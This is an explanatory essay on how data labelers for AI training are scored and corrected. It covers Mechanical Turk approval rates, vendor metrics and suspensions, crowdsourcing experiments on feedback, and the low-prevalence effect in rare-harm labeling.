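For a 2021 project on summarizing whole books, OpenAI used many of the same labelers and added another form of feedback. A second labeler often wrote detailed comments on a finished task, and the first labeler could respond. Letting labelers respond is a sensible precaution when reviewers are unreliable, as they were in Anthropic's red-teaming study. If the first labeler explains their choice, the requester may discover that the reviewer made the mistake or that the guideline allows both answers.

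In 2022, OpenAI needed labelers for a much wider range of material, some of it sensitive, and used test scores mainly to decide whom to hire. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model replies and wrote their own replies to delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its researchers on the first two tests and an average of 6 out of 7 on the third, but treated these as soft cutoffs. In a later anonymous survey, the labelers it hired praised the researchers' helpfulness and communication, but only 19 people answered, and the survey did not include candidates who had failed the tests.

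The same project shows that whether a labeler's answer counts as an error can depend on when they give it. OpenAI told workers to put helpfulness to the user first when labeling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A labeler who preferred a helpful but slightly risky reply could therefore be right in one phase and wrong in the next. Both the labeler and anyone comparing their scores across the two phases need to know about the change.

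### What labs disclose in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages but has only one paragraph on crowd workers. Anthropic hires them through data work platforms to choose between replies, attack models and evaluate safety. It requires the platforms to share its commitment to fair pay and safe workplaces, and its contracts include standards for worker wellness. The paragraph does not cover how workers are scored, whether they see their scores, or what they can do about a mistaken score.

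Anthropic or its vendors may tell workers much more than this, but outsiders can't check, and many people could be affected. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms over eleven months. They produced about 133 million exchanges, or some 2,700 each. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Office hours and video calls with researchers would be hard to provide for that many people, so what a labeler hears probably depends mostly on the vendor.

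Openly released models don't supply the missing information. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and writes that as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open preference data and the methods used to collect it. He considers Nvidia's HelpSteer series the largest of the recent human preference datasets released for models.

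When a vendor manages the labelers, a correction has to pass through more people. The vendor wants to know what was wrong with a batch so it can improve the next one, but according to Lambert, labs that can't easily fit new data into their training systems take a long time to find out. Since vendors usually deliver in weekly batches, a labeler could repeat a misreading for weeks before hearing about it. The lab may also comment only on the batch as a whole, in which case the vendor would still have to work out whose labels caused the problem.

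Highly paid experts often work through companies of this kind too. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes Mercor, Surge, Outlier (which belongs to Scale AI), DataAnnotation and Micro1 as middlemen between professionals and developers such as OpenAI and Meta. Some of the jobs pay $150 an hour or more. Even well-paid workers may not be told why their work stopped, as the screenwriter who lost seven projects in about three months found.

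### Approval rates on Mechanical Turk

On Mechanical Turk, the most important score is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that requesters accepted. Requesters can use it to decide who may see a task. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 52 requesters, 46 of whom had used Mechanical Turk. One considered anything above 95% good, another required 98%, and a third required 99%. Requesters also disagreed widely about how many tasks a worker should have completed, with minimums of 50, 100 and 1,000.

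When cutoffs are high, a few rejections can disqualify a worker from tasks. Suppose a worker has 500 approved submissions and no rejections, and then one requester rejects 10 new ones. The worker's approval rate falls to 98.0%, which is enough for the second requester but not for the third. To get back to 99%, the worker needs another 490 approvals in a row.

Amazon said in a statement quoted by TechStory that the overall rejection rate is "very low" and that workers can look up how often a requester has accepted work in the past. But if rejections are rare, most workers will have very high approval rates, so requesters can set their cutoffs close to 100% and still find enough workers. Even a rare mistake by a requester can then shut a worker out of many jobs.

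Requesters reject work for widely varying reasons. Some of those who spoke to Rothschild and colleagues compared submissions with answers they had prepared themselves. Others treated the most common answer as correct and rejected work that didn't match it. Requesters also looked for suspicious patterns, such as always choosing the first option, or recorded keystrokes to catch bots. Some relied on a general impression of whether the work looked good.

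One requester's team rejected workers who finished much faster than the team had in its own trials. This could catch people who click at random, but also experienced workers who are quick. Of the requesters who explained how they estimated the time a task would take, 12 made a rough guess, nine timed members of their own lab, and three ran a formal pilot with workers.

An approval rate combines all these judgments into one number. A worker who sees it fall from 99% to 98% learns that their access to work is at risk, but cannot tell from the number alone whether they misread a guideline, worked too fast or disagreed with a mistaken majority. The rate can also fall because requesters are dishonest. Rothschild and colleagues describe mass rejections, in which requesters reject legitimate work to get more labor for free.

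The interviews also suggest that requesters seldom consider how they contribute to bad data. They tended to blame workers for disappointing results but praised the data when results were good, and none of the 52 requesters described an individual worker as good. Most of the requesters were doing research, so commercial labeling companies may behave differently. The interviews took place in late 2022 and early 2023, and the interviewers found many of the participants through their own networks.

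### Unclear metrics at labeling companies

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* gives the workers' account, based on a survey of 160 US data workers and interviews with 15 of them between April and July 2025. The largest groups worked for Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Many rated search results or AI answers for Google through these vendors and their subcontractors.

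The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) campaigns for better conditions in this kind of work. It tested the survey on its own members, then distributed it through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The percentages describe the 160 respondents and should not be taken as estimates for the whole industry. The report also contains careless errors, such as describing 31% as "nearly a quarter".

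The survey asked whether employers clearly stated the metrics workers had to meet to remain in good standing. Only 14% said the metrics were completely clear, while 50% found them somewhat unclear and 36% very unclear. These figures add up to 100%, so there was apparently no option such as "mostly clear". Some people with minor doubts may therefore have chosen "somewhat unclear", but the missing option is less likely to explain the "very unclear" answers.

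In the interviews, a worker for Digitive, a GlobalLogic subcontractor, said they never got a clear answer about which data the company collected or what the metrics were for. Another, who had worked on several platforms, described having work rejected without explanation and asked how anyone could improve that way. A Telus worker received a weekly rating based on quality-control tasks, but had been trained only on simple cases, while the real work included much harder ones.

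A GlobalLogic worker in Texas had to reach 97% accuracy using documents that did not cover many of the AI answers. Such a target makes sense only if nearly every item has a clear answer. The researchers themselves would have fallen more than 20 points short of it when comparing OpenAI's summaries. Checking a date is much less subjective than comparing two summaries, but the GlobalLogic raters also judged qualities such as tone and relevance.

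Changing instructions make the scores even harder to interpret. If a requester revises a guideline between two tests, a lower score may only mean that the labeler is still following the old version. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions in quick succession and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the poor or unusable work, though that number is only one worker's impression.

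Some workers could challenge a review, at least in theory. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business described being marked down by a reviewer who had none, and then appealing. Managers often preferred to avoid the effort of a proper appeal and advised workers to raise their average by doing more good tasks. This is practical advice for a worker who only wants a better score, but it leaves the mistaken mark in the record, and the reviewer may repeat the mistake with other people.

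Workers are also measured on speed, which can conflict with accuracy. Of the 160 respondents, 69% had to meet estimated times for their tasks, and more than half of those felt the times were often too short to do the work accurately. One Telus worker described getting five minutes' pay for checking a video, even if it lasted three hours. On one Outlier project, workers had two hours to make a model fail and were paid nothing if they ran out of time. A red-teamer paid this way learns whether an attack succeeded, but may not learn whether a failed attempt was a good idea.

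Workers most want an explanation when they are suspended. In the survey, 31% of respondents had been suspended, and 88% of those went unpaid during the suspension. AWU-CWA and TechEquity write that labeling companies often use automated systems to flag workers who miss their targets, and may suspend them until they pass another test. A former Outlier worker received a notice about violating community guidelines, asked support for details, and got what looked like a template reply. Three months later, a manager who knew the worker got the account restored. The worker concluded that an automated flag had been the only reason for the suspension, but never found out for certain.

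Researchers in Europe heard similar complaints. Ter Hoeven, whose team interviewed 137 data workers there, told WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* that it is often unclear how the platforms' algorithms make decisions, and that platforms make those decisions almost impossible to dispute. This makes it less likely that the American findings are due only to the union's recruitment methods, although neither study can show how common the problem is.

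Platforms have a reason to keep some things secret. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, has heard that revealing why an account was suspended would help scammers, but she objects that "you don't punish the good people to punish the bad people". A platform could still tell a worker whether the problem was accuracy, speed or a suspected rule violation, and have a person review the case, without revealing which questions were tests.

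## Whether correction during the work raises accuracy

Labelers often want explanations, but requesters also need to know whether explanations improve the labels. Researchers have tested this in several experiments, mostly with Mechanical Turk workers and on tasks with checkable answers, such as finding faces in photographs or naming the nutrients in a meal. None of the experiments used safety labels, where the right answer is more often disputed.

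### Showing labelers the right answer

*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, reports a detailed test of visible gold questions that Amazon ran. The task was to draw a box around every face in a photograph. There were 140 photographs with 1 to 14 faces each, and workers could do as many as they liked. The researchers scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the true box by the total area the two boxes covered. A perfect box scored 100 and a missed face scored 0. Boxes drawn where there was no face didn't lower the score, so it measures missed faces much better than false alarms.

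After submitting a gold photograph, workers saw the true boxes next to their own. They also saw how many faces they had missed, how many boxes matched no face, and how accurate each of the other boxes was. They could not go back and correct the photograph. Each group of workers got a different version of the scheme:

| What the workers got | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No feedback | 73.7 |
| Gold questions at the start, with a warning | 75.5 |
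| One gold question for every four ordinary ones, with a warning | 75.5 |
| Many gold questions early and fewer later, with a warning | 75.7 |
| One gold question for every four ordinary ones, with a bonus | 74.7 |
| Adaptive testing, a score banner, bonus tiers and blocking | 79.3 |

The three versions with a warning each raised accuracy by just under two points. All three gains are statistically significant, but the tests compared submissions, not people. Only 24 people worked in the group without feedback, and some workers did many more photographs than others. One person who did a tenth of a group's photographs and scored 20 points below everyone else would lower the group's average by two points, so the effect of the feedback is less certain than the test results imply.

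Hettiachchi and colleagues warned workers that they could lose access to future tasks if their accuracy was too low, although they didn't block anyone in these versions. When they offered a bonus for good work instead, accuracy was 74.7, not significantly different from the result with a warning. Every group that got feedback also got a warning or a bonus, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from learning and how much came from trying harder.

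The last version added several features at once. Workers who failed a gold photograph immediately got another one, and the system blocked those who failed three in a row and had a low average. A banner showed workers their running accuracy and bonus tier, but not their rank among other workers. Accuracy was 79.3%, which is 5.6 points above the result without feedback (the paper's "7.5%" is the relative increase), but blocking may explain some or all of the extra improvement.

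Suppose ten workers each label the same number of photographs. Nine of them score 79 and the tenth scores 26, so the average is 73.7. If the requester blocks the tenth worker and the others take over the remaining photographs, the average rises to 79, even though no worker has improved.

Many workers in the visible-gold groups also quit on their own after a few photographs. Hettiachchi and colleagues consider this a good sign, because the checks may have driven away careless people. That is useful to a requester who only wants better boxes, but even the two-point gain may partly reflect who stayed. The extra improvement in the last version came mainly from photographs with many faces. The researchers suggest that the banner made workers notice how much a few badly labeled photographs could lower their average. But if careless workers tend to skip faces in crowded photographs, blocking those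 workers would produce the same pattern.

Visible gold still did better than the alternatives Hettiachchi and colleagues tried: paying in proportion to the number of faces, paying a bonus for each correct box, splitting photographs into smaller tasks, and having workers build on one another's boxes. None of these beat the ordinary task without feedback, and most did significantly worse.

### Answers, explanations and statistics

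Showing labelers the true outline of a face makes mistakes in their own outline obvious. But a labeler who marks a quoted slur as harmful and learns only that the answer was "safe" still has to guess why.

Mamykina, Smyth and colleagues, in *Learning from the Crowd*, tested feedback that included reasons. They had 240 workers look at 20 photographed meals and decide which ingredients supplied protein, fat, carbohydrate or fiber. One group got a dietitian's answers on the middle ten meals, with a comment explaining the answer for each ingredient. No workers got feedback on the first five or last five meals.

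Workers started at about 76% accuracy. Between the first five meals and the last five, accuracy rose by 7.5 points in the group that got a dietitian's answers and explanations, and fell by 0.6 points in a group that got no feedback, so practice alone doesn't explain the gain. This is strong evidence that expert correction can teach people a factual task. But no group got the answers without the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much the explanations added.

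Complete examples can also teach people how to approach a task. In *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) compared five ways of training workers to answer difficult questions by searching the web. Of the five, showing workers an expert's solution worked best on nearly all measures. Workers learned even more from other workers' solutions after the researchers filtered these by length, so a requester may not always need an expert to write the examples.

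A very different kind of feedback gives labelers statistics about their whole record. *UT Austin in the TREC 2012 Crowdsourcing Track's Image Relevance Assessment Task* (Jung and Lease, 2012) describes a system that automatically sent individual error reports to workers judging whether images matched a search topic. Each report gave the worker's accuracy and several other measures, plotted their performance on a graph, and showed which answers the system had marked as wrong. Two of the measures were the share of relevant images the worker identified and the share of irrelevant images they correctly rejected. These two measures would differ between labelers A and B in the earlier example, who had the same accuracy but opposite thresholds.

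Jung and Lease had not yet analyzed whether their reports improved anyone's work. One worker found the report "useful to figure out what I've done", but another asked what the graph meant. Jung and Lease sent reports only to workers who had already proved reliable, partly because they sometimes reused gold answers and worried about cheating. This left out the workers with the most to learn, and it would have made it hard, even in a later analysis, to separate the reports' effect from the workers' existing skill.

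The project had no answer key either. The system treated an answer as correct when enough workers agreed on it and said they were confident. This kept the cost to about $40 for some 44,000 labels, but the system could report a correct minority answer as an error.

### Before the work or during it

In the Amazon study, average accuracy was the same whether workers got gold questions only at the start or throughout. But when workers got them only at the start, or got no feedback at all, the quality of their boxes declined as they did more photographs. With gold questions throughout, quality stayed about the same. Careless workers leaving may again explain some of this difference, but a training session at the start is probably not enough for long jobs.

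With regular testing at one gold question for every four ordinary ones, 20 of the first 100 photographs produce no new data. The version with frequent early tests and fewer later ones used only 11 gold questions and worked about as well.

*Training Workers for Improving Performance in Crowdsourcing Microtasks* (Gadiraju, Fetahu and Kawase, 2015) also compared training before the work with correction during it. Its 1,200 workers did four kinds of task, including detecting spam and judging the sentiment of a text. One group had to complete training first, another received training whenever they got an answer wrong, and a third had no training. Trained workers performed up to 5% better and finished up to 41% faster, though typical gains would be smaller.

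The time saved could matter more to workers than the accuracy. At a fixed price per item, someone who takes 41% less time earns about 70% more per hour, not counting time spent on training. But as Hettiachchi and colleagues point out, every question in the version with correction during the work had a known answer. A requester who already had all the answers wouldn't need labelers, so real projects can't correct people this often. Gadiraju and colleagues also report that training got rid of malicious workers, which would raise average performance even if the others learned nothing.

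People can feel that they have learned more without doing better. In *Exploring the Effects of Goal Setting When Training for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Rechkemmer and Yin randomly assigned workers different training goals, such as reaching a certain level of performance or learning a skill. The goals changed how much workers thought they had learned, but not how much they actually learned or how well they did afterward. A requester should therefore test people after training instead of asking them whether it helped.

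### Experts, other workers and the labeler

Having labelers correct one another could save scarce expert time. Mamykina and colleagues tested this with four more groups in their nutrition experiment. In two of them, workers learned whether others had judged their answer right or wrong, with explanations of supposed errors. Their accuracy did not improve (changes of −0.2 and −0.4 points).

Each verdict combined the opinions of five workers. The verdicts were right 81% of the time overall, but only 63% for nuts. A labeler who gives the right answer and is told it is wrong may well abandon it.

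The other two groups saw other people's answers without being told whether any answer was correct. Seeing only the most popular answer raised accuracy by 1.6 points, which could easily be chance. The most popular answer matched the dietitian's for only 27 of 60 combinations of meal and ingredient. For avocado, 22% of workers chose fiber alone, and only 8% gave the dietitian's answer of fiber and fat. Requesters who reject work that doesn't match the most common answer would often have rejected correct answers here.

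Workers who saw the full range of answers and how many people had chosen each improved by 3.0 points. Mamykina and colleagues call this gain significant and recommend the method because it is so cheap. But the p-value of 0.02 doesn't allow for the six groups they tested. Multiplying it by six, the usual correction, gives about 0.1, so the result needs repeating. The method might work because the most common mistake was leaving out a nutrient, and other people's answers could remind workers of what they had missed. It would probably help less if people mostly added labels that don't belong.

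Labelers can also check their own work. In *Shepherding the Crowd Yields Better Work*, Dow, Kulkarni and colleagues asked workers to review six products they owned, a task that, much like writing example replies for a model, has no single right answer. After each review, one group ticked off on a checklist the features they had included, such as a comparison with other products. For a second group, a member of the research team assessed the reviews using the same checklist and wrote comments. A third group got no assessment. The instructions gave all three groups the main points of the checklist.

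The team member rated every review on a nine-point scale without knowing which group it came from. Reviews averaged 6.35 with self-assessment, 6.01 with outside assessment and 5.69 with neither. The difference between the two assessed groups could be due to chance. Self-assessors improved by about 0.25 points with each review, while those with outside assessment improved by 0.10, a gain that was only borderline significant.

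Workers revised 56.5% of their reviews after feedback from an outside assessor and 24.8% after assessing themselves. But the assessor spent about 60 hours over seven days, and the workers who assessed themselves did at least as well. Their self-ratings could not replace an expert's, since they scored their own reviews 1.8 points higher than the expert did.

However, the comparison has a serious weakness, because Dow and colleagues analyzed only 105 of the 207 people who started. They kept 73% of those who got no assessment, 49% of those with outside assessment, and 30% of the self-assessors, or 20 people. Many of the others had quit, and some had copied their reviews or taken breaks that disrupted the assessments. The researchers excluded people who left the assessed groups very early, but did not do the same for the unassessed group. If people who quit early tend to write worse reviews,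 this would make assessment look better than it was. Dow and colleagues suggest that poor workers may have left when they realized someone would judge their work.

Ratings by other Mechanical Turk workers also showed no significant difference between the three groups. These raters agreed only weakly with the expert, so they might have missed a real improvement. Asking labelers to go through a short checklist takes so little effort that it is worth trying despite these results.

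Labelers can also help one another by discussing their answers. *Working in Pairs* (Ho and Yin, 2018) had workers tell Siberian huskies from malamutes, read license plates and transcribe speech, with 250 to 388 workers on each task. Workers first answered alone, then saw a partner's answer and had two minutes to talk before giving a final answer. Final answers were significantly more accurate on all three tasks. Majority votes on the dog photographs were wrong about 20% of the time when people had worked alone and about 10% of the time when they had talked.

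These tasks had known answers, unlike OpenAI's summary comparisons, so Ho and Yin could show that discussion corrected mistakes as well as producing agreement. The workers could point to evidence, such as a dog's eyes or a blurred letter, which may be harder to do when two people disagree about what counts as harmful.

### Whether the lesson carries over

A correction is much more valuable if it also improves the labeler's later work. Ho and Yin tested this by having some workers discuss two items and then do the next two alone. Discussion improved the answers to the discussed items, but on the solo items these workers did not do noticeably better than workers who had never talked to anyone.

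Ho and Yin then looked for conditions under which the benefit would last. They switched to a nutrition task in which workers chose the meal with more of some nutrient, and varied whether the solo questions drew on the same fact as the discussed ones and whether workers also got an expert's explanation. Discussion followed by related questions didn't improve later solo work (386 workers), nor did discussion and an expert explanation followed by unrelated questions (432 workers). Solo work improved only when workers also got an expert explanation and then answered related questions (334 workers).

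A final experiment with 494 workers suggests that the explanation produced this gain. Everyone got expert explanations, but only half discussed the questions first. On later questions, the discussion group made errors 27.3% of the time and those who had worked alone 22.7%. The difference isn't statistically significant, but there is no sign that discussion added anything.

The chat logs help explain why so little carried over. A pair might work out that peanut butter has more protein than a banana without learning whether it has more than cream cheese. They needed the more general lesson that nuts are a good source of protein. Mamykina and colleagues found a similar pattern with expert feedback. Accuracy rose by 11.1 points on five ingredients that recurred in different meals, compared with 7.5 points across all ingredients.

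Correcting a safety labeler's mistake about a quoted slur will probably help most with other quotations. It may do nothing for veiled threats, even though both are part of the same job. To make the correction help more widely, the requester should explain the rule behind it and give the labeler several different examples.

Even the successful experiments measured learning over a very short time. Ho and Yin's workers did six items in all, and Mamykina and colleagues tested their workers within the same 20-meal job. Dow and colleagues didn't measure long-term learning. These experiments can't show whether a labeler would remember a correction a week later.

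### A year of direct and relayed feedback

Much of the work for AI labs is more complex than these tasks and lasts far longer. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) followed two groups of labelers at IBM for about a year. The labelers wrote conversations to test AI models that answer questions from a collection of documents. They had to ask questions that were difficult for the model, search for relevant passages it had missed, and correct its answers.

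Seven in-house labelers could message the researchers, talk to them on video calls and get immediate, personal replies. Another 40 worked for an outside company and could communicate only through its representative, who met the researchers once a week and decided how to pass on their comments.

The two groups started out much alike. In a small pilot, both wrote conversations that were too easy for the model. The researchers gave them feedback, improved the instructions and added automatic hints to the software. Both groups then wrote harder conversations, but the in-house group changed much more:

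| Average per conversation | External, pilot | In-house, pilot | External, main phase | In-house, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Model answers corrected | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

Part of the difference comes from length. The in-house labelers found about 2.3 different passages per question and the external ones about 1.7, a much smaller gap than the one between the totals.

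Reviewers later accepted 87% of the in-house conversations and 69% of the external ones. The external group's work was probably weaker than the 69% suggests, because the outside company rejected 309 of its workers' 800 conversations before IBM's reviewers saw any. If the reviewed conversations were typical of those the company passed, only about 42% of the 800 would have passed both checks.

But the direct feedback may not be the reason. IBM paid its in-house labelers by the hour and the external ones only for accepted conversations, which gave the external labelers good reason to work fast. In-house labelers averaged 60 to 75 minutes per conversation, and external ones averaged 30 to 45. Five of the seven in-house labelers had at least five years' experience, while 16 of the 24 external labelers who answered a survey had less than three. The similar pilot results make it less likely that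 experience explains the whole difference, but experienced people might also learn faster from the same feedback.

The in-house labelers also did the reviewing, and Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that these reviewers may have preferred their own group's conversations. As a check, the researchers looked at automatic comments about problems such as too few corrections. Of the external conversations that reviewers rejected, 74% had at least one such comment, which suggests that many of the rejections were justified. But 60% of the accepted ones also had one, and reviewers could often repair those. Reviewers also accepted 72% of a set of conversations written entirely by AI, a slightly higher rate than for the external labelers. The AI had received no feedback in video calls, so the acceptance rate is a poor measure of what feedback achieves.

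Rosenthal and colleagues conclude that closer feedback improved quality but reduced quantity and diversity. The in-house group's total was lower mainly because it had only seven people. They produced about 1,500 conversations, or more than 210 each, while the 40 people in the external group produced about 5,000, or roughly 125 each. The paper doesn't report how many hours each person worked, so it's unclear whether feedback slowed them down. The difference in group size also affects diversity, since 40 people will probably think of a wider range of questions than seven, however they receive feedback. Within each conversation, the in-house group drew on more varied passages.

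Rosenthal and colleagues recommend combining the two groups, with external labelers writing the conversations and in-house labelers reviewing and repairing them. Direct contact with the in-house labelers also helped the researchers correct their instructions. These labelers told them what was confusing, and the researchers used the complaints to rewrite the guidelines and training videos for everyone. Many of the same problems turned up in the external group's work. The external labelers could send questions through the company, but the researchers never received comments from them on the training materials.

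## Telling labelers about systematic bias

Labelers A and B each scored 82% on a test in which half the replies were harmful. Ordinary work usually contains much less harm. Suppose that only 200 of 10,000 replies are harmful, and that A and B keep the same habits:

| | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies wrongly flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 588 | 93.5% |
| B | 12 | 2,940 | 70.5% |
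| Someone who marks everything harmless | 200 | 0 | 98.0% |

If the requester reports only accuracy, A gets far more praise than B despite missing five times as much harm, and a labeler who never flags anything gets the most praise.

Labelers A and B have biased thresholds, which affect all their work. Labelers can also treat particular groups, topics or writing styles differently, for example by flagging swearing in one dialect and letting it pass in another. These problems need different feedback, because telling someone to flag less won't fix a habit of over-flagging one group and may make them miss more harm elsewhere.

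### Counting the cost of each error

Labeler A could see both kinds of error in a confusion matrix, but couldn't tell whether to change anything without knowing how much each kind matters.

Suppose the requester decides that one miss does as much damage as ten wrong flags. A's errors are then equivalent to 60 × 10 + 588 = 1,188 wrong flags, and B's to 12 × 10 + 2,940 = 3,060, so B's errors do more damage. If a miss is as bad as 100 wrong flags, A's errors are equivalent to 6,588 wrong flags and B's to 4,140. The two labelers' errors do equal damage when a miss is as bad as 49 wrong flags.

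Telling labelers how much worse a miss is than a wrong flag also gives them a rule for doubtful cases. If a miss is ten times as bad, they should flag anything with more than a 1-in-11 chance of being harmful. If it is 49 times as bad, they should flag anything above 1 in 50. A labeler who only wants a high accuracy score should flag a reply only when it is more likely harmful than not. With A's and B's sensitivity, that labeler would miss about 80% of the harmful replies and score 98.2% accuracy.

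Labelers can't calculate such odds precisely, but people seem to respond to what a target is worth. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward makes people less likely to overlook rare targets.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists call this tendency the low-prevalence effect. In the experiment that made it well known, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target and reduced the share of trials that contained one from 50% to 1%. Misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. The paper also lists screening baggage, reading mammograms and spotting road hazards among the tasks where the effect appears.

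*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change.

Telling people after each item whether they were right appears to make this worse. Studies that did so found a shift almost one standard deviation larger, though the estimate is imprecise (interval 0.08 to 1.86). Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results were never published. Caruso and colleagues could analyze fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria.

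Wolfe (2022) offers an explanation in *How one block of trials influences the next*. When targets are rare, most of the errors that feedback reveals are false alarms, so people learn to report fewer targets. This would be a serious problem for labeler A, who made 648 errors on the 10,000 replies, 588 of them wrong flags. If the requester corrected every error, 91% of the corrections would push A toward flagging less, even if the requester was mainly worried about misses. Corrections on the balanced test would push A toward flagging more, because 15 of A's 18 errors there were misses.

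*False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests that people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. This produces a neutral threshold on a balanced test. If A did the same on the 10,000 replies, A would make about 115 errors of each kind and miss about 57% of the harmful replies.

Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from bias. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists. They also describe experiments in which feedback made both experts and novices more reluctant to identify rare blast cells, a sign of blood cancer. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* reports one experiment in which accuracy was 68.6% with feedback and 66.8% without, a difference that could be chance, but feedback strongly affected people's threshold for calling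 a cell a blast. A requester who looked only at accuracy would have missed that effect.

Withholding feedback can cause the opposite drift. Caruso and colleagues discuss one line of research in which people sorted items along a continuous scale and began to include more borderline items in a category as it became rarer. A labeler who sees hate speech less often might similarly start flagging milder remarks. In visual search, however, withholding feedback has mostly just prevented the usual reluctance to report rare targets.

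Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks in which people look at images. Judging whether a reply is harmful depends more on interpretation, so the effect could be weaker or stronger for that task.

### Choosing the mix of teaching examples

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the low-prevalence effect, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one helped people find more of the rare targets. It alternated short bursts, in which targets were common and people got feedback, with longer stretches in which targets were rare and people got no feedback. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they mainly lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target.

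The effect of such a burst can outlast the session. For his 2022 study, Wolfe analyzed answers from users of DiagnosUs, a medical labeling app, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Each block had 80 images, either 20% or 50% of them melanomas, and people got feedback on every answer or on none. After a block with feedback, people were more reluctant to call lesions in the next block melanomas if the earlier block had few melanomas, and more willing if it had many. Blocks without feedback had little or no effect on the next one.

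These shifts persisted when people waited more than two hours between blocks, and they lasted through the second half of the next block. But people did not get clearly better at telling melanomas from moles. They had learned how often to answer "melanoma", which helps only if the same threshold is right for the next batch.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) is a field experiment on the same app that comes much closer to a requester's real decision. In it, 290 people looked for blast cells in images. In every group, 20% of the ordinary images showed a blast cell. A third of all the images were visible gold questions, and either 20% or 50% of these showed blast cells, depending on the group.

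When the gold questions matched the ordinary work, people missed roughly 35–40% of the blast cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other cells. Balanced gold questions reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, so the errors were much more evenly divided. AI models trained on the labels showed the same pattern.

Part of the change may have come from the prizes. People competed for money and were ranked by their scores on gold questions. In a group where half of the gold questions showed blast cells, a lower threshold for reporting them earned a better score. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from learning about blast cells and how much came from learning how to win.

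Collecting more labels doesn't reliably correct systematic bias. With matched gold questions and yes-or-no answers, nine people's combined judgments still missed 28% of the blast cells. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalyzed, only 10% of the cells were blasts, and individuals missed 51.1% of them on average. Because more than half of the answers about blasts were wrong, a majority vote among seven people missed even more of them than one person did.

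The mix of examples matters in text labeling too. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, recruited 255 Mechanical Turk workers to judge whether products matched a shopper's search. The right answer was "not matching" for 82.67% of the test items. Workers first had to pass a training section, then got further training questions during the job, with an explanation whenever they were wrong. The researchers gave five groups different mixes of training answers:

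| "Not matching" in training | One worker's average accuracy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | – |
| 23.3% | 70.8% | – |
| 47.3% | 74.9% | 87.67% |
| 56% | 76.3% | – |
| 84% | 79.0% | 85% |

Individual workers scored best when their training resembled the test, partly because they had learned to choose the most common answer. They correctly labeled 83% of the "not matching" items, compared with 70% in the group that had rarely seen that answer in training. But majority votes were most accurate when training included nearly equal numbers of "matching" and "not matching" answers, perhaps because training that favors one answer leads workers to make the same mistakes.

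The advantage over training that resembled the test was less than three points, and Le and colleagues report no significance test. Only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the training. The groups also differed in the share of "off topic" answers, as well as in the balance of the two main labels.

Epping and colleagues recommend separate sets of gold questions for measuring labelers and teaching them. The measuring set should have the same proportion of harmful items as the ordinary work, while the teaching set can have a higher one. This is sensible, but measuring one person this way takes many questions when harm is rare. If 2% of items are harmful, a labeler would have to judge about 2,500 gold questions to see 50 harmful ones.

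A cheaper option is to put extra harmful items among the hidden gold questions, calculate each labeler's miss and false-flag rates, and apply those rates to the ordinary mix, as in the table for A and B. This works only if the extra items don't change the labeler's threshold. Wolfe's results are encouraging. Without feedback, the average threshold was 0.31 when 20% of the lesions were melanomas and 0.34 when 50% were, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

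Some experiments have instead used false feedback, telling people they had missed targets that were never there. This can improve detection, but it would be a bad way to treat labelers because it puts invented mistakes on their record and gives anyone who notices good reason to ignore real corrections. Balanced teaching examples don't require lying, since the requester can tell labelers that the examples contain more harmful content than usual.

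### How far to move a threshold

For labeler A, useful feedback might read: "You missed 15 of 50 harmful replies and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 harmless ones. In this project, one miss counts as much as 50 wrong flags, so please flag more doubtful replies, such as the three below." From this, A learns what to change and why, and can use the examples to judge which doubtful replies to flag.

A could still overcorrect. If A moved to the midpoint threshold, misses among the 10,000 replies would fall from 60 to about 30, and wrong flags would rise from 588 to about 1,460. A would add about 29 wrong flags for each extra harmful reply caught, which is worthwhile if a miss is as bad as 50 wrong flags. If A continued to B's threshold, each further catch would add about 82 wrong flags, which is too many. "Flag more" is therefore good advice for A only up to a point, and the requester should measure again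 before repeating it.

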